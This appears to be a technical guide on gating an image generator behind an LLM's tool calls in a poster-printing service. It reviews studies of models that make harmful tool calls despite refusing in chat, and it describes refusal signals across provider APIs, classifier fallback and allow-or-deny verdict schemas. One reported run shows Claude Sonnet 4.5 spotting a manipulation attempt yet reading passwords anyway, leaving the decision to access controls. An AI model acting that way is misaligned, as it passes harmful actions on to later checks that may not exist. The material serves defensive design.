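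Withholding the call also prevents only the harm that the tool itself would do. Mistral-7B made no call for 273 of the harmful requests, but it gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge to 64.5% of those. In the poster service, a model that does not call draw_poster might still explain in the chat how to forge a licence.

### What a chat refusal predicts

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models withhold harmful tool calls as often as they refuse harmful requests in ordinary conversation, as a developer choosing an upstream model might expect. The study gave five open-weight models 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. The prompts came in sets of three. One put the request in plain chat with no tools, another offered tools such as one for changing a student's grade, and the third offered the same tools and added pressure to comply.

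They then took the harmful requests that each model had refused in chat and counted how many led to an unsafe call when the model had tools. The table leaves out the prompts with added pressure. Its last column covers only runs whose system prompt contained safety instructions.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused requests that led to an unsafe call with tools | The same, with safety instructions |
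|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen made unsafe calls for more than twice the share of its refused requests that Llama did. A model's refusal rate in chat is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a service like the poster shop.

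The figures in the table compare two runs, and in the run with tools the model may not have refused at all. They are therefore better evidence of whether a model still refuses once it has tools than of whether it calls a tool while refusing. Gupta and colleagues describe *Mind the GAP* as having posed each request twice in the same way, but in that paper Cartagena and Teixeira looked for the refusal and the call within one run.

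The wording of the prompts also changed between the two runs. The chat prompts didn't mention tools, while the others explicitly asked for particular ones. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from being told to use a tool rather than from having one. The poster service has both, since customers ask for a picture and the model has a tool for making it.

### The link between refusing and calling

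Gupta and colleagues also looked for a reason inside the models. A language model represents a prompt as long lists of numbers. For each model, the researchers averaged these lists over harmful chat prompts and over harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages. Earlier work had linked this difference to refusing, and they call it the refusal direction. A prompt's refusal activation is a single score for how far its numbers lie along this direction.

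When the prompts came with tools, the average refusal activation on harmful requests fell in four of the five models, with no clear change in Llama. Prompts that led to unsafe calls also tended to have lower activation. When a random prompt that led to an unsafe call is paired with a random one that did not, the first has the lower activation 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

To test whether the weaker signal caused the calls, the researchers reset it in the tool runs to its value in the matching chat runs. This removed 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 13% to 34% in the other four models. In most of the cases it fixed, the model made no call at all, which would be the right result for a forged licence. But strengthening the signal enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of the harmless ones in Mistral and Llama, so a request for the dog's licence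 would usually fail too.

The refusal direction may not be a clean measure of refusal. Removing it should make a model refuse less, as it did in Command R, Mistral and Llama, but it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. At the point in the network where the researchers measured it, only Command R's direction passed a standard check that removing it barely changes the model's answers to ordinary prompts. The wording of the prompts also changed along with the tools, which could partly explain the weaker signal.

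Nawal and colleagues found a similarly loose connection in their seven models. They estimated a direction for refusing in text and adjusted it as the model decided whether to make a call. Compared with adjusting a random direction, this changed the rate of harmful calls in four of the models, with effects ranging from a fall of 71.4 percentage points to a rise of 11.9.

Training models to refuse in text can reduce harmful tool calls. Nawal and colleagues trained each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, none of which involved a tool. Harmful calls then fell by 61.5 percentage points for Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 for Hermes-3 and 19.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, and these three models still made at least 94.9% of the harmless calls. Of the other four models, two stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, one produced a stream of repeated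 call markers, and Llama-3.2-3B's harmless calls fell to 80.7%. Each model was trained only once, so it's hard to know how much of this would happen again.

Refusing a request and not calling the generator are related, but how closely depends on the model. Training a model to do one does not reliably make it do the other.

### From data tools to picture tools

The rates for a picture tool could be lower than those in the three studies. Fetching a web page or opening a file is often harmless in itself, and a model may reasonably do so before deciding whether to refuse. Drawing a forged licence is itself harmful, so a model that recognises the problem has less reason to call the tool before deciding.

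They could also be higher. Nawal and colleagues rewrote harmful requests piece by piece to see which part discouraged the models from making a call. The requested action, such as explaining how to produce a drug, made the largest difference, at 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the specific details. In a picture service the requested action is nearly always to draw something, so only the topic and the details distinguish the forged licence from the joke. If models respond to picture requests in the same way, they would have less evidence that a request is harmful. But the results varied widely between models, and the rewriting sometimes changed more than one thing at once.

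The models have also changed since Cartagena and Teixeira collected their data in February 2026. OpenAI's examples for its image tool now use GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September.

The poster service can measure its own rate without running the generator. It can give its upstream model a version of draw_poster that records each call and draws nothing, send the model a few thousand forbidden and permitted orders with the real system prompt, and count the calls, ignoring the text of the replies. Each call for a forbidden order is a request for a forged licence that would have reached the generator, and each permitted order without a call is a dog poster that would not have been drawn. The service would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

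### Treating the call as a request

One run in *Mind the GAP* shows how a model and a tool's access controls can each leave the decision to the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a tool for managing passwords, and the user's message tried to persuade it to ignore its rules. In its reasoning, the model recognized the attempt as manipulation and decided not to go along with it. It then called the tool to read four passwords and keys anyway, reasoning that it could "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission".

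In that run, access controls blocked the calls. The poster service's loop has no such controls and treats a call as the model's approval of the picture. If the model relies on a later check when it makes the call, the service would print the licence without any check.

The orchestrator should therefore treat a call as a request for a picture and let the gate decide. In the loop, this means putting a condition in front of the generator:

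```
        if call.name is "draw_poster" and gate(call, conversation) is "allow":
            picture = run_generator(call.prompt)
```

Some of the gate's rules can be ordinary code, such as a limit of one picture per order and a ban on further calls after a block. Deciding whether the prompt describes a forged licence takes judgement, so the gate needs a separate verdict on that. The generator runs only if the model calls it and the gate allows the call, so a model that refuses and makes no call still stops the generator.

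Cartagena and Teixeira tested such a gate with fixed rules that blocked forbidden calls and removed private data from the tools' output. Under the neutral prompt, the gate reduced the share of runs in which private data reached the model's reply after a forbidden call. The reduction was 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The gate had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, although the test could have missed a reduction smaller than about 10 to 13 points. A developer should therefore expect a model to attempt forbidden calls about as often with the gate as without it.

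The fixed rules also flagged 3.8% of the runs with permitted requests, ranging from none for Claude to 14.2% for DeepSeek. Some of these flags were correct. When a user asked for just one setting in a configuration file, DeepSeek retrieved it and then requested the entire file, including secrets. A gate that blocks the second call in such a case still lets the user have the setting from the first.

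## Refusal signals that model interfaces return

The gate has to detect whether the upstream model refused, and the model's interface sometimes returns that information. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send a few data fields with the text of each reply, and those fields mark some refusals. Other refusals appear only in the text, as ordinary prose.

### Classifier refusals and written refusals

Suppose the poster service uses Claude Opus 5.5 as its upstream model. Anthropic runs safety classifiers alongside this model, and they can block a reply before it starts or cut it off partway. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* separates refusals by the form in which they reach the developer's code:

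- If a classifier intervenes, the response has a field called stop_reason with the value "refusal".
- If the input fails a validation or copyright check, the service returns an error with a 400 code.
- If the model itself declines, the response is standard text.

Every successful response has a stop_reason, which records why the model stopped writing. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, the most common value is "end_turn", which means the model finished its reply naturally, while "tool_use" means the model is calling a tool. When Claude writes its own apology about the false birth date, it has finished a reply, so the stop_reason should be "end_turn", the same as for an ordinary answer.

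The company's *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, June 2026) contradicts this, stating that the model's own refusals also carry the stop reason "refusal". The newer reference pages list them as standard text. The poster service can work with either behavior as long as its gate blocks on "refusal" and never treats any other stop reason as approval of a picture.

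A classifier refusal is easy to mistake for a success because it comes with HTTP status 200, the standard code for a successful request, and its content is often an empty list. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a separate object gives a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a written explanation. Code should display the explanation but not parse it, because the wording isn't stable. The category can be null, so Anthropic recommends checking for the value "refusal" instead of relying on the category.

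A forged licence fits none of the four specific categories, which cover cyberattacks, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's private reasoning. If a classifier caught the order, it would probably report either no category or "general_harms", which covers the rest of the usage policy. Anthropic's page does not list what "general_harms" includes. The poster service should therefore expect many refusals of forged licences to come from the model, as prose.

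Classifiers can also stop a reply that is already under way. Anthropic tells developers to treat any partial output as incomplete and discard it. For the poster service, the partial output might be forty words about a crest and a portrait photo, which is enough for a generator to produce an image. If the service receives the reply as the model writes it (streaming), the stop reason arrives only near the end. An orchestrator that passes text on as it arrives will therefore have acted on the partial output before it receives the refusal signal.

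After a classifier refusal, Anthropic requires developers to remove or reword the refused message or clear the conversation, because otherwise the refusals continue. The sample code clears the whole conversation, so if a customer then writes "the same again, but with a paw print", the model has no record of the first order. A service that wants to limit how often people can retry has to count refusals outside the conversation.

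Two other Anthropic products report refusals differently. In a batch, where a developer submits many requests at once, a refused request has the result "succeeded" and the stop reason "refusal". In Managed Agents, a refused turn can have the stop reason "end_turn", so code must also check the type in the details.

### OpenAI's refusal field

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced a `refusal` field. Structured Outputs makes a model's reply follow a schema, which is a format supplied by the developer. The poster service, for example, might require a reply with a single field called `prompt`. A refusal doesn't have to follow that schema, so OpenAI's interface returns it in the `refusal` field instead.

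In the announcement's example, the refused reply has no content, and its finish_reason (OpenAI's counterpart to the stop reason) is "stop". Normal replies have that value too, so a gate that reads only the finish reason would miss the refusal. OpenAI's current guide, whose examples use GPT-5.6, describes the same field. In OpenAI's newer Responses API, the refusal is an item of type "refusal" within the reply's content.

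Developers have reported that the refusal field stays empty in plain chat. In the forum thread *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, one developer posted a GPT-4o mini reply that reads "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that," with a null refusal field and a finish reason of "stop". In the same thread, a harmful request sent to a version of GPT-4o with a strict schema returned a filled refusal field and no content. These are a few tests on old models. OpenAI's current guide covers only structured replies, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the reports about plain chat.

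The thread also describes a refusal inside a valid structured reply. The model put "I'm sorry…" in the schema's "response" text field and left the refusal field null. In the poster service, the apology would end up in the "prompt" field, as it can when a developer forces a tool call. OpenAI's guide suggests telling the model to return empty values or a set sentence when the user's input doesn't suit the task. This is sensible for extracting dates from emails, but a service with a generator must keep both the empty values and the set sentence from becoming prompts.

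Some of OpenAI's sample code would be risky to copy into an orchestrator. One Python example prints the refusal, then continues to the branch for replies that ended with "stop" and prints the content. If a developer replaced printing the content with a call to the generator, the generator would run with no prompt after a refusal. The Go version avoids this by returning as soon as it finds a refusal. The 2024 announcement calls the refusal field a string in one place and a boolean (true or false) in another. Its example shows a string, so code that tests whether the field equals "true" would never find a refusal.

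OpenAI's interface also returns the finish reason "content_filter" when a filter interrupts a reply, which may then be incomplete. If OpenAI detects suspicious cybersecurity activity above certain thresholds, it may suspend access to some models, and requests then return an error with the code cyber_policy. GPT-6 Astra's safeguards can also end a long, harmless task. Notebookcheck reported before the model's release that ChatGPT users can review the flagged action, but that the task stops if it runs through the API.

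### Google's finish and block reasons

Google's Gemini interface returns different signals for a blocked prompt and a blocked reply. When a filter blocks the prompt, the response contains no candidates (Google's name for the model's replies) and gives a block reason in the `promptFeedback` field. When a filter blocks the reply, the response contains a candidate with a finish reason but no content. In the Google developer forum thread *FinishReason*, a member said that the HTTP status is 200 when the server blocks a request.

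Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists text finish reasons including SAFETY, PROHIBITED_CONTENT and SPII, which stands for sensitive personal information. SAFETY comes from filters that developers can adjust and that are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. A poster service that uses one of these models and checks for SAFETY will never receive it unless the developer turns the filters on. Developers can't adjust the filters for child sexual abuse material and personal information.

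According to Google Cloud, an image model that declines a request usually returns a sentence saying that it can't generate unsafe images, with the finish reason STOP, the same as for a normal reply. If a filter blocks the picture, the finish reason is IMAGE_SAFETY, IMAGE_PROHIBITED_CONTENT or something similar. Google also publishes numeric support codes that show what type of content a filter detected and where. For example, one code means that the filter detected a celebrity in the prompt, and another that it detected one in the picture. None of the listed categories is specifically for forged documents.

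Some blocks come with no useful reason. In *Gemini-3-pro-image-preview response finishReason other*, chao_ren posted a response with empty content and the finish reason OTHER, and asked what had caused it. Google uses OTHER for any reason its other values don't cover, and its documentation mentions unsupported languages alongside it. The poster service can't tell whether such a response is a refusal or a fault, so it should draw nothing, without accusing the customer of breaking the rules.

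### What the gate should check

An orchestrator that handles only errors will treat most of these signals as successes. It catches 400 codes and lost connections but passes everything else to the next step. A graph of failed requests won't show these refusals either, even if a classifier refuses a third of requests, so Anthropic advises developers to log refusals as a separate event.

An orchestrator that checks only the stop reason will block replies marked "refusal" or "content_filter", but it will miss refusals that Claude or Gemini writes as ordinary text, because those replies have a normal stop reason. If the orchestrator forwards replies as prompts, it will send those refusals to the generator.

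Empty content causes a different fault. One of Anthropic's sample functions has a branch for each important stop reason and a default branch that returns the reply's text, or an empty string if there is none. A chatbot would show the customer a blank message, but a pipeline that uses the string as a prompt would run the generator on an empty prompt, as apparently happened with the red sports car in LTX-2.5. Empty content isn't a reliable sign of refusal either, since Claude sometimes returns an empty reply with "end_turn" because it treats its turn as complete.

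The names for refusal signals also differ between interfaces. Amazon's Bedrock service offers Claude, and AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* shows a refusal with the stop reason "refusal". But AWS's *MessageStopEvent*, which documents another Bedrock interface, lists "guardrail_intervened" and "content_filtered" among the possible values, but not "refusal". According to the British government's AI Security Institute, its testing framework Inspect reports Claude's "refusal" as "content_filter". A gate that blocks only a fixed list of stop reasons can therefore miss refusals after a team switches cloud provider or library.

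Conditional invocation avoids most of these problems, because the generator's prompt comes only from a tool call. The poster service can make its loop stricter by also requiring the right stop reason:

```
reply = ask_upstream_model(conversation, tools = [draw_poster])
if reply.stop_reason is "refusal":
    record the refusal, show a standard message, and stop
show reply.text to the customer
if reply.stop_reason is not "tool_use":
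    stop
```

The stricter loop looks at the calls and passes each one to the gate only after checking the stop reason. A new or unexpected stop reason now results in no picture. The loop also ignores a call to draw_poster if a classifier cut the reply off after the call.

The length limit can also cut off a reply in the middle of a call. Anthropic advises sending the request again with a higher limit. The orchestrator should not repair the incomplete call, since the missing part of the prompt might be what makes the image a joke licence.

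### Retrying a refused request on another model

A developer can configure Anthropic's interface to retry a request on a different Claude model after a classifier refuses it, which the company calls fallback. Suppose a school orders a poster showing how a virus enters a cell, and a classifier on Opus 5.5 misclassifies the request as dangerous biology and refuses it. If fallback to Opus 4.8 is on, the interface sends the same request to Opus 4.8, which calls draw_poster to make the poster.

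When the first model's classifier refuses a request and a second model answers it, the orchestrator receives one ordinary response. In Anthropic's example, the stop reason is "end_turn", the refusal details are null, and the model field names the model that answered. If the second model calls a tool, the stop reason should be "tool_use". In both cases, a gate that checks for "refusal" does not detect the classifier's refusal.

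When another model takes over after a refusal, two traces of the refusal remain. A content block of type "fallback" marks where the switch happened and gives the category of the refusal. The usage record, which is mainly for billing, lists every attempt and labels the successful one "fallback_message".

The usage record is better to check than the fallback block, because the block doesn't appear in every exchange the second model handles. For about an hour after a conversation falls back, Anthropic's service sends later requests that have fallback switched on straight to the second model. No model declines these requests, so there is no fallback block. This saves time and money if the school's next message asks for brighter colours. But if a customer's false licence triggered the fallback, the customer's further attempts in that conversation also go to the second model without passing through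 the first model's classifiers.

Developers can also add fallback through middleware, a component in Anthropic's programming library that sits between the orchestrator and the interface and automatically retries refused requests. Someone on the poster service's team might install it to reduce complaints, without knowing that the gate depends on the refusals it hides. Anthropic's advice to switch fallback on for every path, including error handlers and background jobs, makes this more likely. Anthropic considers a request without fallback unprotected because the user may not get an answer, but fallback weakens the gate.

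OpenAI has also sent some flagged requests to another model, according to *Cyber Safety*, a page about its coding product Codex. When OpenAI wrote the page, only a test version of one Codex program told users that this had happened, and the other programs were due to start doing so within days.

### Calls made before the handoff

Fallback is most awkward when the classifier steps in after the first model has already called a tool. Suppose the poster service streams its replies, and a customer orders the licence with the false birth date:

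1. Opus 5.5 writes "Here's your card" and a complete call to draw_poster.
2. A classifier stops the reply.
3. The interface adds a fallback block and hands over to Opus 4.8, passing on only the text that Opus 5.5 wrote, not the call.
4. Opus 4.8 continues from "Here's your card" and, in this example, declines. The response ends with "end_turn".

When the orchestrator sends this conversation back for the next turn, Anthropic's rules require it to drop any call to the developer's own tools that came before the last fallback block. The rule is about the conversation's history, but it also shows that the call is no longer valid. A classifier stopped the reply that contained the call, and the model that took over never saw it.

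An orchestrator that runs calls as soon as they arrive has already drawn the licence by then, and deleting the call from the history doesn't undo that. The final response looks normal, and the refusal has not affected the generator. OpenAI's guide lists handling a call's arguments as soon as they are available as a use of streaming, so developers have a reason to build orchestrators this way.

The poster service can prevent this by waiting for the complete response and running only calls that come after the last fallback block. It can instead turn streaming off. Anthropic then leaves out everything the first model wrote before the refusal, so the cancelled call never reaches the orchestrator. The customer waits a little longer for the reply to start, but this matters less for a service that mails its product.

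If the classifier interrupts the call itself, the arguments are incomplete. Bricken and colleagues note that such a call is not valid JSON, the standard text format for structured data, so an ordinary program can't read it. Some streaming code tries to read incomplete JSON to show results sooner, and that code shouldn't be connected to a generator.

Waiting for a refusal doesn't help with hosted tools, because they can run before the refusal arrives. Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, a page on the cost of retries, covers this case. One kind of retry continues the interrupted reply without repeating the tools, while another runs and bills them again. If a hosted image tool behaved the same way, it would produce one picture before the refusal and possibly a second on the retry.

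### Why providers offer fallback, and the risk for a generator

Anthropic says it sets safeguards for each model and policy category based on the model's capabilities. Depending on the category, a flagged request may go to a less capable model or end in a refusal. Bricken and colleagues write that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 are deliberately conservative, so the classifiers sometimes flag harmless technical requests. They present fallback to a less capable model as a way to release Fable 5 sooner for all other requests.

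Anthropic's pricing is a clue to which refusal categories have more false positives. The company charges for a refusal that comes before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, these are "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction". It doesn't charge for such refusals in "cyber" or in "general_harms", the category that would probably cover a forged licence. Some customers with harmless orders would presumably get a "general_harms" refusal, and fallback would help them.

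Letting a weaker language model answer is less risky when the danger lies in what the model knows. For example, a weaker model gives less useful help with malware. With a forged licence, though, the image generator makes the harmful thing. Any recent language model can write an eighty-word prompt describing a crest, a photograph and a licence number, and the picture will look just as real if Opus 4.8 wrote the prompt instead of Opus 5.5.

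With fallback, one model's answer is enough, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key lock opens only with both keys. Anthropic permits two fallback models for Claude Fable 5.1. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the three models lets through 5% of forbidden orders, classifiers stop the rest, and the misses are independent. About 14% of forbidden orders would then get through the chain, compared with 5% for the first model alone. The real increase is probably smaller, because models from one company are likely to miss similar requests. The chain also stops if a model refuses in its own words, since only a classifier refusal triggers fallback.

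The poster service could leave fallback off and write its own retry for refusals in the "bio" and "cyber" categories, where the main worry is the language model's knowledge. Refusals with "general_harms" or no category would stand. The school would get its virus poster, but a dog owner whose joke licence triggered a classifier would have to contact customer service. Alternatively, the service could keep fallback on and send every call from a fallback model to a separate check before it draws anything.

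| Signal | What it means | What the poster service should do |
|---|---|---|
| A 400 error, or an error with the code cyber_policy | The input failed a check, or the provider has suspended access | Draw nothing, and don't reword the order and retry automatically |
| Stop reason "refusal" | A classifier declined, perhaps partway through the reply | Discard any partial text and calls, record the refusal, and show a standard message |
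| A filled refusal field, or a content item of type "refusal" | The model declined to give a structured reply | Show the refusal and draw nothing |
| "content_filter", SAFETY, IMAGE_SAFETY, or a block reason for the prompt | A filter blocked the prompt or the output | Draw nothing and record the reason |
| OTHER, an unknown value, or no value | The cause is unclear | Draw nothing and apologise for a technical problem |
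| "end_turn", "stop" or STOP, with text and no call | The model finished its reply, which may be a refusal, a question or ordinary chat | Show the text and never use it as a prompt |
| Empty content with a normal ending | The model had nothing to add, or something failed | Draw nothing, and ask the model again at most once |
| "max_tokens", "length" or MAX_TOKENS | The reply hit the length limit, and a call may be incomplete | Ask again with a higher limit, and don't run the incomplete call |
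| A fallback block, or "fallback_message" in the usage record | Another model answered after a refusal in this conversation | Ignore calls before the last fallback block, and send later ones to a separate check |
| "tool_use" with no sign of fallback | The model is asking for a picture | Send the call to the gate |

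## A separate allow-or-deny verdict

When a tool call requests an image, the gate still needs a decision on whether to generate it. Providers' refusal fields cover only some refusals, so a developer may want to define their own allow-or-deny verdict for the gate to check before every run of the generator.

### The schema and the gate

The poster service's verdict could have three fields:

```
decision:          "allow" or "deny"
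category:          "none", "forged_document", "real_person" or "other"
approved_prompt:   text, or null
```

For the dog's licence, the verdict would contain "allow", the category "none" and an approved prompt about a spaniel's laminated card. For the licence with the false birth date, it would contain "deny", the category "forged_document" and null in place of a prompt. The category is for the log and the message to the customer. The gate sends only the approved prompt to the generator.

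A "deny" blocks the run whatever the other fields contain. An "allow" counts only if the whole verdict is valid:

```
function gate(reply):
    if reply is missing, late or cut off:
        return deny
    verdict = parse(reply)
    if parsing failed or verdict does not match the schema:
        return deny
    if verdict.decision is "allow"
       and verdict.category is "none"
       and verdict.approved_prompt is not empty:
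        return allow
    return deny
```

| What the gate receives | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A valid "allow" | "allow", "none", a prompt about the spaniel | Allow |
| A valid "deny" | "deny", "forged_document", null | Deny |
| "Deny" with a prompt filled in | "deny", "forged_document", eighty words about a licence | Deny and discard the prompt |
| "Allow" with a violation | "allow", "forged_document", a prompt | Deny |
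| "Allow" with no prompt | "allow", "none", null | Deny |
| Nothing, or nothing in time | The request times out | Deny |
| Malformed output | An apology in prose, or "approved" instead of "allow" | Deny |
| Truncated output | "allow", "none", half a prompt | Deny |
| Two decisions | "deny" followed by "allow" | Deny |

Several of these cases are easy to mishandle elsewhere in the code. If another part of the service checks whether approved_prompt contains text, instead of calling the gate, it will generate the forged licence when a "deny" arrives with a prompt filled in. In the truncated case, "allow" has already arrived, so a program that reads verdicts as they stream in could start the generator on half a prompt. When a name appears twice, many JSON parsers keep the last value without reporting an error, so the gate needs a parser that rejects duplicates.

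### Constrained decoding

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a program picks one according to the scores. Ordinarily nothing stops the model from leaving out a bracket or writing an apology where the verdict should be. Constrained decoding prevents this by masking the tokens that would break the schema. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe it as a loop:

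1. Start with an empty output.
2. Work out from the schema and the output so far which tokens may come next.
3. Run the model on its prompt plus the output so far, which gives a score for every token.
4. Discard the scores of all tokens that the schema doesn't permit.
5. Pick one of the remaining tokens.
6. Stop if this token marks the end. Otherwise, add it to the output and return to step 2.

Suppose the customer wants the false birth date and the model has reached the value of the decision field. It gives 90% probability to a token that would begin an apology, 8% to "deny" and 2% to "allow". The schema permits only "deny" and "allow", so the mask removes the apology, and the other two probabilities scale up to 80% and 20%. If the program picks the most likely token, the verdict is "deny". But if it samples at random from these probabilities, as many programs do by default, one run in five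 allows the licence. The mask raises the risk from 2% to 20% because it shares the apology's probability between both verdicts in proportion, instead of adding it all to "deny". The poster service should therefore pick the most likely token, at least for the decision.

The speed of constrained generation depends on the software. Geng and colleagues compared six implementations on real schemas. For function calls, Llama 3.1 8B took about 15 milliseconds per token without constraints and about 30 with two of the implementations. With a third, Guidance, it took about 6, because Guidance skips ahead wherever the schema allows only one continuation. Apart from the prompt, the schema fixes most of a verdict's text.

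OpenAI's and Google's implementations supported the fewest schemas, but their output reliably matched the ones they accepted. They may not support a rule that links two fields, such as requiring the category "none" with every "allow". Either way, the gate's own code should check such rules.

The gate also still needs its other checks, because a mask can't prevent time-outs or replies that reach the length limit. Enforcement by the provider doesn't always increase the share of valid replies. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) reports a small test of three models in which sending the schema to the provider for enforcement raised that share for two Gemini models but lowered it from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4.

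### A schema with no "deny"

A developer who wants only a better prompt may define a schema with a single field for the prompt, or a decision field whose only value is "allow". In the example above, removing "deny" from the schema would leave "allow" as the only permitted token and raise its probability from 2% to 100%. Neither schema gives the model a way to refuse. At best, it can put an apology in the prompt field, as with a forced tool call.

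In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models and found that answer formats without a refusal option made models more likely to comply with unsafe requests. Adding a refusal option substantially reduced unsafe compliance for several of the more capable models.

The list of categories can cause a milder version of this problem. If the list contained only "none", "forged_document" and "real_person", an order for a poster that threatens a neighbour would fit neither violation, and the model might output "none" and then "allow". The value "other" covers violations that the developer didn't foresee.

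### The order of the fields

Each new token depends on the output so far, so the order of the fields can affect the decision. If the schema puts approved_prompt first, the model has to handle that field before it chooses between "allow" and "deny". If it writes eighty words there about a crest, a portrait photo and a licence number, those words become part of its input for the verdict. A finished prompt usually comes with an approval, which may make "allow" more likely, and the name "approved_prompt" adds to this effect.

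If the model decides before it writes the prompt, it may allow a joke licence for a dog and then leave the dog out of the prompt. The poster service can avoid both problems by having the upstream model write the prompt in its tool call, then sending the finished prompt in a separate request that returns only the decision and the category.

A schema that asks for a reason can put it before or after the verdict. The judge model in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), which scores other models' replies in experiments, returns a "yes" or "no" label followed by a reason. The reason can't influence the label because the model hasn't written it yet. Putting the reason first lets the model work through a borderline order before deciding, but the verdict takes longer and is more likely to hit the length limit. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) mentions hybrid systems that let a model reason freely before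 the constrained part of its output begins. It is still unclear how much the position of the reason changes an allow-or-deny decision, but the poster service can test this by running the same orders through both versions of its schema.

### Valid form and correct judgement

The case for a structured verdict rests on three premises:

1. The generator runs only if the gate returns "allow".
2. The gate returns "allow" only for a valid "allow" verdict.
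3. Ordinary code can recognise a valid "allow" without interpreting any language.

If they hold, refusal text cannot start the generator, whatever its wording or language. This gate would stop the 60 refusals a day that the phrase search missed in the earlier example, because it doesn't rely on recognizing refusals.

The main objection is that a well-formed "allow" can still be wrong. If customers order 2,000 forged documents a day and the model wrongly allows 5% of those orders, the gate will pass 100 forged documents a day.

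Structured output can match its schema and still be wrong. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks, such as extracting data from a receipt or calling functions. Without constrained decoding, four of the five models sometimes broke the schema. With it, every output was valid, but some were still wrong. One task required a model to call two functions, one to search the web and one to send an email. The smallest model made only the search call. This was valid because the schema required only one call. Another model made both calls, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

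Larger models have the same problem. All 21 models in *The Structured Output Benchmark* produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. Enforcing the schema changed their accuracy by at most about three percentage points in the three models tested. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) had six leading models copy data from documents into JSON. In one domain, 90% of the outputs were valid, but the pass rate for their content was 12.5%. None of the models produced valid output for a schema with 369 fields, which is a good reason to keep a verdict small.

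These tasks mostly involve finding and copying information, so the error rates don't carry over to judgements about forged licences. Studies also disagree about how constrained decoding affects answer quality. Geng and colleagues measured gains of up to 4%, while *When Correct Isn't Usable* reports that it made some models worse at their tasks. A developer should therefore measure wrong decisions with the constraint switched on, as it will be in the product.

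### How the format of tool descriptions affects refusals

The format of a model's input can also change how often it refuses. A model that can call tools usually receives their descriptions as schemas, with nested JSON fields for names, types and required arguments. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the same harmful requests as a plain chatbot and as an agent, with a role description, instructions for using tools and the tools' schemas in the agent's prompt. The model refused 58% of the requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent.

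To find out which part was responsible, they measured how well the model's refusal direction, the internal signal that Gupta and colleagues had studied, separated harmful requests from harmless ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.927 in chat and fell to 0.740 with the full agent prompt, mostly when they added the tool schemas. Rewriting the schemas as plain text raised it to 0.885, while keeping the JSON but replacing its words with nonsense raised it only to 0.776. Two other models showed much the same pattern, so the format of the tool descriptions seems to matter more than their meaning. This is a cleaner comparison than the one by Gupta and colleagues, whose prompts with tools also had different wording.

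Pan and colleagues then built a safeguard called SafeKeep, which separates the verdict from the tool call. The same model first reads the request and plain-text descriptions of the tools, then answers YES if the action would be unsafe and NO otherwise. After a NO, the agent runs as usual with the original tool schemas. After a YES, the system blocks the tools and starts the reply with a short apology, which the model continues.

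On 176 harmful requests, SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate of four models from 23.8% to 70.6%. A control version that kept the JSON descriptions in the judging step reached 45.0%, so asking for a separate verdict helped, and using plain text helped further. But the share of matching harmless requests that the models handled correctly fell from about 98% to 89%, based on the published accuracy figures.

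GPT-5.4 mini was an exception, refusing more harmful requests with the JSON descriptions (66.4%) than with the plain text (57.4%). But the accuracy figures imply that it handled only about 57% of harmless requests correctly with the JSON, compared with 87% with the plain text.

This study varied the format of the input, not the reply, so it doesn't measure the effect of asking for a verdict in JSON. It does suggest that the model issuing the verdict should have no tools and should be told about draw_poster in an ordinary sentence. A developer who copies SafeKeep should also replace its YES with "deny" and its NO with "allow". YES means unsafe, and a programmer who took it for approval would allow unsafe requests and block safe ones.

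### Who issues the verdict

The upstream model can issue the verdict in the same reply as the prompt. This requires no extra model call, and the model already has the whole conversation. But if it misclassifies a request for a forged licence as a joke, it will probably make the same mistake in both the verdict and the prompt. A separate request to the same model adds a call but allows different instructions, as in SafeKeep. A different model may make different mistakes, provided it receives enough of the conversation to determine that "the same again, but make it look real" refers to a licence.

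Better instructions are a poor substitute for a better model, according to Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They separated two reasons why a model might refuse more unsafe requests. It may have become better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or it may simply refuse more of everything. If H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe ones, then

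d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means that the model distinguishes better between safe and unsafe requests. A lower c means that it refuses more readily.

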